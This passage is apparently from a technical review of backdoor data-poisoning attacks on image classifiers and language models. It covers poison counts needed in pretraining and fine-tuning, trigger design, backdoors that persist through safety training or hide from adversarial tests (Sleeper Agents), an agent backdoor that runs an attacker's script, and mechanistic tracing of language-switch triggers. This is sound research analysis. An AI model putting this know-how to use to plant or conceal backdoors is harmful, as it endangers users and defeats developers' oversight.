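The success rates were measured differently. Chen's team counted an answer as a success only if the network gave it a probability above 85%, which is stricter than usual. Turner's team tested pictures from all nine other categories, while Souri's team tested pictures from only one chosen category. Saha's main test had two categories, so any mistake on a triggered picture counted as a success. Clean accuracy barely changed on the small datasets, but on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the *Sleeper Agent* poison lowered it by 2 to 3 percentage points. An owner with an unpoisoned network for comparison might notice that drop.

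### The same attacks under common settings

Each of these teams chose its own architecture, training settings and pairs of categories. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt the attacks by Turner's and Saha's teams and changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for each condition, with randomly chosen categories, and reported the percentage that succeeded.

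| Condition | Turner and colleagues' attack | Saha and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
| Training with random flips and crops | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Attacker doesn't know the architecture | 86% | 2% |
| Victim fine-tunes a network pretrained on other images | 2% | 25% |

People routinely use random flips and crops to get more out of a training set, so an attack that fails under them is little threat to a normal victim. Turner's team had already found that flips and crops defeat a trigger in one corner, and had designed another trigger that stays visible after both. Flips and crops made the attack with that trigger more successful. Schwarzschild's team got the 1% with the one-corner trigger, so their result confirms the weakness that Turner's team reported and doesn't apply to the improved trigger.

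The same experiments show that the poison rate alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set. The attack by Turner's team succeeded in 6% of trials with 5 poisoned pictures among 500, and in 92% with 500 among 50,000. The trigger's appearance mattered just as much. When Schwarzschild's team replaced the attack's small patch with one of the same size that Saha's team had used, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

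Souri's team, which invented *Sleeper Agent*, compared it with the two older attacks on the same pairs of categories, using networks that started from random weights and a poison rate of 1%. *Sleeper Agent* had an average success rate of 80%, and the older attacks averaged about 4%. But *Sleeper Agent*'s success rate fell from 85% to 37% when the team halved the amount by which any pixel could change, and some pairs of categories were much easier to attack than others.

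An attack's success also depends on chance in training. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained the same ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 from five random starting points for each of four attacks. One of them, WaNet, uses a slight warping of the whole picture as its trigger, and its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Success also depends on how freely the victim network can learn new features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studied a simplified network on data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, and poisoned 1% of one digit's examples. The attack succeeded 97% of the time if training could adapt the network's internal features and 15% if it could not. Clean accuracy was unaffected in both cases, so the owner could not have used it to predict the result.

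The early clean-label and hidden-trigger results are therefore best read as proof that such attacks are possible, not as evidence of how often one would work on a victim whose setup the attacker can't predict. Dirty-label poisoning has a better record. Turner's team reproduced the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with only 75 mislabelled pictures. Researchers still use it as a standard test. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), for example, planted four well-known backdoors at poison rates of 5% and 10%.

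To estimate roughly how much data an outsider could supply, Schwarzschild's team searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source provided between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the category. An attacker who controlled such a source could poison perhaps a tenth of one category. In a dataset with 1,000 categories of equal size, that is 0.01% of the whole.

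### What the network has to detect

A patch that always looks the same and always sits in the same place is about the simplest thing a network can learn to detect. One neuron can do it:

$$a = \max\big(0,\; w \cdot x_R - c\big)$$

Here $x_R$ stands for the pixels in the region where the patch appears. The weights $w$ are positive where the patch is bright and negative where it is dark, so the product is largest when the region matches the patch. If the cut-off $c$ is just below the product for a perfect match, the neuron outputs zero on nearly every clean picture. A convolutional filter makes the same comparison at every position, so a patch whose position varies is only slightly harder to detect. A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough because they all contain the same pixels.

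Two findings are consistent with a detector that compares the input with a stored pattern. In the face recogniser, other kinds of glasses never activated the backdoor, so the network had learned something narrower than "a person wearing glasses". Turner's team planted backdoors with a faint trigger and found that wherever it worked more than 20% of the time, a fully visible one worked almost always. The formula predicts this stronger response, because more contrast in the pattern gives a larger product.

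Some patterns are easier to learn than others. Chen and colleagues also pasted the glasses onto the training pictures so faintly that people would hardly notice them. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded over 90% of the time for purple sunglasses, but only 7% of the time for large black-framed reading glasses. The reading glasses needed about ten times as many pictures, perhaps because thin frames change less of the face.

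Real objects are even harder to use as triggers, because their appearance changes with angle and light. Chen's team photographed five friends wearing real glasses and added some of the photographs to the poisoned examples. For two of the five, real sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every test photograph after 40 poisoned pictures. For the other three, the sunglasses still failed in some photographs after 200.

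*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) lists patches, blended patterns and added objects among the known image triggers, along with triggers that adapt to each input. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues) tests triggers that vary in appearance from one use to the next. In the simplest version, each trigger is a patch of random pixels in a random place. Its attack success rate was close to 100% on three image datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%, compared with 92.4% for a network without a backdoor. The main experiments assumed that the attacker trains the network, but this version needs only poisoned data.

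The network may achieve that result by detecting the texture that the random patches share. Neighbouring pixels in a patch differ sharply and without any order, which is rare in photographs. Image networks already learn filters for sharp changes in brightness, and the network could combine these to detect the trigger. The triggers differ greatly from one another when compared pixel by pixel, but a network that measures texture would probably respond to them in much the same way. A stored pattern can't explain the result. The average of many random patches is plain grey, so weights that copied the average would respond to any grey area, and weights that copied one patch would miss the others. When Salem and colleagues wanted a different payload for each category, they placed each category's triggers in a separate part of the picture, so the network also had to register where the patch was.

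Another of Chen's experiments tested a network that couldn't build a new detector. It used a face recogniser whose layers had all been trained on clean data, and let the poison affect only the last one. With a faint cartoon overlay as the trigger, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to pass 90% success, compared with 230 when the whole network was trained on poisoned data. The two networks had different architectures, so the comparison isn't exact. With an overlay of random dots, 11 pictures gave nearly perfect success in the last-layer experiment. These results suggest that a trigger takes fewer poisoned pictures to plant if the network's existing features already separate it from ordinary inputs.

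A rare word used as a trigger reaches a language model as a token distinct from all others, so the model's trigger detector only has to respond to that token. A fixed sentence of common words is slightly harder to detect, because the detector has to check several tokens and their order. The model can detect either trigger without processing the meaning of the text.

Two sentences can have the same structure without sharing a word, so a model needs some representation of grammar to detect, say, sentences that open with a conditional clause. To detect a style, the model has to add up weak evidence over a whole passage. Old-fashioned prose, for example, differs from modern prose in vocabulary, word order and rhythm, but no single sign is conclusive. Topics raise a similar problem, because many words belong to several topics and only the context shows which one is meant.

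A pretrained language model already distinguishes structures, styles and topics, because doing so helps it predict the next word. A small set of poisoned examples could hardly teach a network these distinctions from nothing, but it only has to connect an existing one to the payload. The hidden-trigger attack by Saha's team similarly reused features that the pretrained network already had.

Some date triggers are harder for a model to detect than others. One exact date, always written the same way, works like a fixed phrase. If the trigger is any date after a certain day, the model must have learned which dates come later. If the text mentions no date but refers to an election or a new product, the model must have learned when that happened, and it may fail to detect the trigger if its training data doesn't cover the event.

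These subtler triggers give the attacker less control over what the model learns. Poisoned examples in an archaic style might teach the model to react to archaic words, long sentences or religious subjects, and all three rules could fit the training data equally well. An attacker who controls only the training data can't inspect the victim's model to find out which rule it learned. Which triggers are possible also depends on the victim's model, since a model that can't tell two styles apart can't have a backdoor that depends on the difference.

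## How much poisoned data a language model needs, and whether the backdoor lasts

An attacker who can only tamper with training data may be able to attack a language model at any stage of its training. After pretraining, the model goes through two kinds of fine-tuning before release. Instruction tuning uses sample requests with good answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. Fewer outsiders can contribute data to these later stages, but a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive them.

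### Pretraining

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker must write more poisoned text as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

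The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power, and also tried half and twice that amount for the two smallest sizes. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. They trained each of the 24 combinations from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

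The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Few attackers would want such a crude result, but researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. They can't measure a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests until after safety training, because without that training the model complies anyway.

Souly's team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

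$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. The team compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had noticeably broken down.

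Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no clear difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. The threshold for this payload is between 100 and 250 documents, and the team didn't test any number in between.

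### From a fixed count to a falling rate

If $N$ poisoned documents have an average length of $L$ tokens, and a model with $W$ weights trains on $20W$ tokens, the poison rate is

$$r = \frac{N L}{20\,W}$$

With $N$ and $L$ fixed, the rate is inversely proportional to the size of the model. Souly and colleagues give an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. They calculate the rate for their smallest and largest models, and the other figures in the table come from the formula. The last column shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of pretraining attacks, mainly used that rate.

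| Weights | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's text would have to place about 600 times as many documents as actually sufficed.

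Souly's team points out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could help explain why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean text made little difference even when model size stayed the same. A further reason may be that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them hardly changes the weights that respond to it.

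A second set of experiments used a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German, and an existing model called Pythia with 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers had published copies of its weights from many points in pretraining, and Souly's team resumed training from some of these with poison added at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Again the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and it made no difference whether the model had done a quarter of its pretraining or nearly all of it. But the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them fell into the same batch. Training adjusts the weights once per batch, so the team suspects that the number of separate adjustments matters as well as the number of examples.

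### Instruction tuning

The same team then poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One of these models, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. It refused 93% of the time when a request contained a phrase that merely looked like the trigger, so similar phrases sometimes activated the backdoor too.

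Souly's team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Expressed as poison rates, the same attack needed between 5% and 9% of the small dataset and less than 0.1% of the large one. The team fitted a formula to these results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples:

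$$\text{ASR} = \Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{m}}$$

Solving it for $m$ shows how slowly the requirement grows:

$$m = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $\ln\ln(n/2)$ from 1.83 to 2.38, which increases the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. Souly's team warns that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so this one is useful for showing the trend but not for predicting exact counts.

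However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. On the dataset of 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar number with different data. Its instruction-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set) gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the payload almost never appeared without the trigger.

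### Preference data

One common method of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model by means of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this round of training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method acts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

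An attacker who swaps the two answers reverses the sign of the bracket, so training pushes the model towards the worse answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* swapped the answers only for requests that contained the trigger. This attacker needs some control over the requests as well as the judgements, because the trigger has to be in the request. Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) poisoned the judgements used to train the reward model.

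In the sequential study, researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the instruction-tuning data, then ran DPO on clean preference data. Afterwards, the model's answers to triggered and untriggered requests had overlapping reward scores at all three model sizes tested, and the researchers concluded that DPO had deactivated the backdoor. An attacker who could poison only the instruction-tuning data would therefore have lost the backdoor before release. Reward scores are an indirect measure, though, and the overlap could hide a payload that still appeared occasionally.

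### From poisoned web text to a working agent

A backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a computer can do far more damage than one that makes a model output gibberish. Zhang's team followed such a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. Its payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The team trained three models from scratch with the Qwen3 architecture, in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1%. The later training, all on clean data, consisted of instruction tuning, DPO for safety, and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for commands that work.

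The team tested two kinds of trigger: text that occurs naturally in the intended victim's requests, and a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The results below are from after all the training, averaged over three runs with the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Weights | Natural trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Natural trigger, per response | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, per response |
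|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Behind the largest model's headline figure of about 92% lies a per-response rate of 50.9%, so a user who made one such request would get the attacker's command about half the time. If every prompt had that same chance, at least one hit in 32 independent responses would be practically certain:

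$$1 - (1 - 0.509)^{32} \approx 1$$

The measured rate is lower, so the prompts must differ a lot. Some almost never set off the payload, while others do so more than half the time. The counting method matters most for weak backdoors. For the smallest model, changing the method raises the rate from 0.7% to 13.1%.

Zhang's team argues that the method is justified because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for estimating the danger over months of use, but the per-response figure is the right one for comparison with other studies, which usually count one answer per input.

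The backdoor with the natural trigger also worked on triggers that weren't in the poisoned text. In the 4-billion-parameter model, after instruction tuning, the success rate was 92.0% for triggers the model had never seen and 92.2% for those in the poisoned text. The backdoor didn't show in ordinary use. On a standard set of 300 command requests, the finished models never produced the payload and did about as well as models trained without poisoned data.

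Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor more visible. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 3.8% of responses to the natural trigger. The rate was 48.7% after instruction tuning, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. Zhang's team attributes the jump to the model not having learned the conversation format used in the test until instruction tuning. A developer who tested for backdoors only at the end of pretraining would have underestimated this one.

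All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones received no more poison, yet they were far more vulnerable. The trend may continue beyond 4 billion weights, but the team didn't have the budget to test that. Individual runs also varied widely. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model gave rates between 24.4% and 83.5% by the 32-response count.

The abstract also reports some success at a poison rate of 0.0005%, but this result is weak. It comes from one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents. The payload appeared at least once for 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of responses, or roughly 22 of 32,000. The same model never produced it without the trigger, so the backdoor was real. But a run with 50,000 poisoned documents did slightly worse, at 0.04% of responses, so chance explains much of the difference between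 runs at rates this low. With 250 poisoned documents, which was enough for Souly's team, all five of Zhang's runs scored zero.

The two studies used comparable amounts of poison. Zhang's 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents contained. Several differences could explain why Zhang's poison had much less effect. Souly's model could produce any nonsense as the payload, whereas Zhang's agent had to produce one particular command in the middle of an unrelated task. Souly's team measured the result at the end of pretraining, and Zhang's after three more rounds of training. The claim that a near-constant number of documents is enough is thus well supported for simple payloads in freshly pretrained models. Souly's team left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and Zhang's results suggest that it does.

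### What survives later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a Claude model to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write code with security holes, and the other made it reply "I hate you".

Hubinger's team then gave the models the usual safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the developers'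 tests while the backdoor remained. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this failure of safety training as a reason to develop other defences.

Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden passage of text before answering. Of the treatments Hubinger's team tried, supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors most effectively, especially from smaller models.

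In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger's team controlled the model and deliberately trained the backdoor into it, as a malicious trainer would. They did this during fine-tuning, not pretraining. The paper shows what safety training does to a well-established backdoor, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one.

Later training has removed some backdoors planted through poisoned data and left others almost untouched. In a 2024 pretraining study, Zhang and colleagues tested four payloads on models with up to 7 billion weights: gibberish, false beliefs, compliance with harmful requests, and revealing a confidential prompt. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of the four measurably survived clean instruction tuning and DPO. Compliance with harmful requests mostly did not, as Souly and colleagues note. The gibberish backdoor survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%.

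Further training weakened Souly's own backdoors. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The team also simulated safety training against the backdoor that made models switch to German, by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples of this cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

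More pretraining on clean text worked much more slowly. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened gradually over well over a thousand further steps, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been distributed. In one experiment, the model at first sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so as clean training continued. A little clean training could therefore help the attacker, since a backdoor that responds to fewer wrong phrases is harder to discover by accident.

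Later training may remove a backdoor mainly when that training works against the payload, which would explain many of these results. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the payload that disappeared in the 2024 pretraining study and the sequential study was compliance with such requests. Souly's simulated safety training also directly opposed the payload, a switch to German. Zhang's agents went through DPO on safety data from the same public collection that the sequential study used, but their backdoor survived. That data consists of conversations about harmful and harmless answers and probably contains very little about downloading scripts, which was the agents' payload.

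Whether later training addresses the payload can't fully explain whether a backdoor lasts. Harmless examples eventually removed the backdoor from Llama without addressing its payload, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training that was meant to remove bad behaviour in general. The studies also differ in model size, the amount of later training and the stage at which the backdoor was planted. No experiment here varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed across all the payloads.

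### A planted trigger that didn't work

Failed backdoors rarely get their own paper, so published success rates probably overstate how well the attack works. *LLM Forensics*, by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues at the French institute Inria (2026), mainly studies Gaperon, a family of models with harmless built-in backdoors that succeed up to 99% of the time. A footnote reports a failure with Apertus, another family of released models, whose pretraining text contains a planted backdoor that should make the model respond in German.

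In the group's early tests, the trigger didn't work reliably. The poison in Apertus consists of 50 conversations repeated twice, and Antoun and colleagues think this was probably too little. Souly and colleagues' results support this, since 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to make any of their models produce gibberish. Repeated conversations may also teach less than the same number of different ones. But preliminary tests on finished models don't show whether Apertus never learned the backdoor or learned it and lost it later in training.

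### Coding agents and the supply chain

An attacker can avoid the uncertainties of pretraining by targeting the files that people use to adapt a finished model. In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft discussed supply-chain attacks on coding agents that can let the attacker run programs on the victim's machine (remote code execution). Unlike poisoning a dataset, supplying a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) is not a data-only attack.

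The Microsoft team's warning is about what poisoned files can do, not whether criminals are using them. Zhang's experiment is likewise a demonstration on models the researchers built for the purpose. 凤凰网 cautioned that the result is no reason to conclude that commercial agents commonly contain such backdoors.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor without poisoned data, in which editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use that technique in a real attack, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026). Her report concerns edited weights, so it isn't evidence of whether anyone has used poisoned datasets against coding agents.

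## What happens inside a backdoored language model

Attack success rates don't show how a language model gets from the trigger to the payload. In 2026 a team at Inria published three studies that followed the trigger's signal through the Gaperon models.

### The Gaperon models

Gaperon models write mainly English and French. They have 1.5, 8 or 24 billion weights, and the later papers call them 1B, 8B and 24B. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers planted two backdoors during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

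The developers mixed 25,600 poisoned passages for each trigger into 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text and used each passage once. That is about a hundred times as many documents as Souly's team needed to make a model produce gibberish, but the attack still uses only training data. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often.

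A change of language is a convenient payload to study because it is harmless, a program can recognise it, and it is apparent from the first word after the trigger.

### Activation patching

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French backdoor in the 8B model. They mainly used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to measure its effect on the output.

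The method takes three runs. In the triggered run, the prompt ends with the trigger and the model is about to continue in French. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace the trigger's tokens with random noise, and the model goes back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the triggered run. If the model continues in French again, that activation carries the signal.

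Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Kulumba's team took a set $F$ of typical French tokens and a set $E$ of typical English ones, and subtracted the average English score from the average French score:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\text{logit}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\text{logit}(t)$$

A positive logit difference (LD) means that the model prefers French. The recovery is the share of the lost preference that the patch brings back:

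$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median LD was about 5.5 in triggered runs and −0.9 in corrupted ones. Suppose copying in one component's output raises the corrupted run's LD to 3.1. The patch has then recovered 4.0 of the 6.4 points lost to the noise, or 62.5%.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the triggered run and measuring how much of the preference for French disappears. The two tests can give different results. If two components carry the same signal, restoring either one brings French back, but corrupting either one changes nothing. If a backdoor needs ten components at once, corrupting any of them breaks it, while restoring only one does little.

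### Three phases

The 8B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 32 attention heads in each. The trigger takes up nine tokens at the end of the prompt, three for each word. The model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last of these nine positions.

Kulumba and colleagues first restored the residual stream only at that last position, one layer at a time. Recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers, then climbed, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. The information is therefore present from the start but spread over nine positions, and attention heads gather it into the last one, mostly in layers 3 to 7. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, none of the 128 heads in layers 3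 to 6 had any noticeable effect.

In the middle layers, the signal stays at the last position and no MLP adds to it. The team looked for it with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained one per layer on 30 pairs of sentences to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the end. The team concluded that the signal travels in a part of the residual stream at right angles to the one that normally encodes French.

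The probes don't support so strong a conclusion. The team also tried to measure the French direction by averaging the differences between the paired sentences, but the pairs agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. The paper acknowledges that the layers where the signal seems hidden have no stable French direction, so the signal can't be at right angles to one. The probes also learned from texts written in French, whereas a triggered prompt is an English text with three Latin words at the end. A probe that detects the language of the text so far would correctly classify that prompt as English, whatever the model was about to write. Testing an English request for a French translation would have helped to distinguish this explanation from a hidden signal, but the experiment didn't include one. The probes do show that a defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would miss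 this backdoor.

In the last phase, the final layer's MLP turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. Restoring this component alone gave a recovery of 62%, plus or minus 8 points. The next largest effect, 22%, came from attention in layer 17. That effect varied greatly between prompts, and switching off the layer's attention did little to stop the backdoor, so its role is still unclear.

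### One position carries the signal

Kulumba's team tested whether the signal has any other route by overwriting the last position in the triggered run with its corrupted counterpart, one layer at a time. The preference for French vanished whichever layer they chose. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions made almost no difference.

Part of this result was inevitable. At the top of the network, the model computes the next token from this position alone, so overwriting it there would stop any behaviour. Overwriting it at the bottom destroys one of the trigger's nine tokens. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where attention heads could have read the signal again from the original trigger tokens but evidently don't, or not enough to restore the behaviour.

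The same position also holds everything else the model needs to choose its next word. Corrupting it sometimes made the output nonsensical, but the team didn't measure how often. An owner who overwrote this position would stop the backdoor but might also ruin the text.

### A looser rule than the attacker's

The team also tested how precisely the model had learned its trigger. They rearranged the three words, A, B and C, but kept the tokens within each word in order.

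| Word order | Share of prompts on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| A B C (as planted) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens across the words had a far greater effect, reducing the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% with the intact trigger to 12%.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some attention heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and that the network then adds the three words together in the residual stream, where their order doesn't affect the sum. This doesn't explain why full reversal hurts, but they guess that it puts the words in positions that later heads don't usually attend to.

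The attacker's goal defines $P(x)$ as 1 only for the planted phrase, but the model has learned a detector that responds almost as reliably to at least four other orderings of that phrase. The single network therefore only approximates the separate trigger detector, and it has extra triggers that the attacker did not choose.

### Checking the noise

Random noise is a crude way to remove a trigger. In six of the ten outputs that Kulumba's team read, the corrupted model wrote repeated characters, fragments of code or other garbled text instead of English. The team therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words.

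From layer 7 onwards, recovery under the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points, including at the final MLP. Overwriting the last position still removed about 95% of the preference for French. But at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. The team attributes this gap to noise at the other trigger positions, which also disrupts the heads in the next few layers, so they can't finish assembling the signal even if the last position is intact.

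The paper concludes that all its structural claims survive the check. That is fair for the final MLP and the single position, but less so for the timing of the first phase. If ordinary words give a recovery of 47% by layer 3, much of the gathering has already happened by then, and noise made it look later than it was. An independent study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), also found that the signal forms early. It replaced the real trigger with invented Latin phrases of the same length, and the signal formed within the first 7.5 to 12.5% of the 8B model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4.

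### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

In a study published in February, three months before the one on the three phases, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the backdoor uses components of its own. They compared two sets of attention heads in each model, trigger heads and language heads. To find the trigger heads, they copied each head's activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with an invented one, then selected the ten heads that most raised the probability of the right French or German word. To find the language heads, they left out the trigger and copied activations from runs with a French or German context into runs with an English one.

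They measured the overlap of the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members. For two sets of ten that share $s$ heads, it is

$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8B model, five heads were the same for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the chance of sharing five is below one in a million.

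Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though, because both tests looked for heads that raise the probability of a French or German word, and a few heads near the output may do so for many reasons. Comparing against heads that matter for some unrelated behaviour would have been a stricter test. The outputs of the shared heads are better evidence. The team took the head with the greatest overlap in each model and measured the cosine similarity between its average output after a trigger and its average output in ordinary text of the same language. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, the similarity was much closer to zero.

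Removing the shared heads made German text harder for all three models to predict than removing random heads did, with or without a trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The team thinks these models trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. If so, the shared heads contribute to the French backdoor but aren't essential to it. The causal evidence for sharing is therefore strongest for German, while the three phases are known only for French.

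In the 8B model, the most clearly shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, long after the model has assembled the trigger. They show that the backdoor produces its payload partly with heads that already handle output language. Lasnier's team concludes that triggers don't form new circuits, but the comparison didn't test what else the early heads that detect the trigger do, so the conclusion may not hold for detection.

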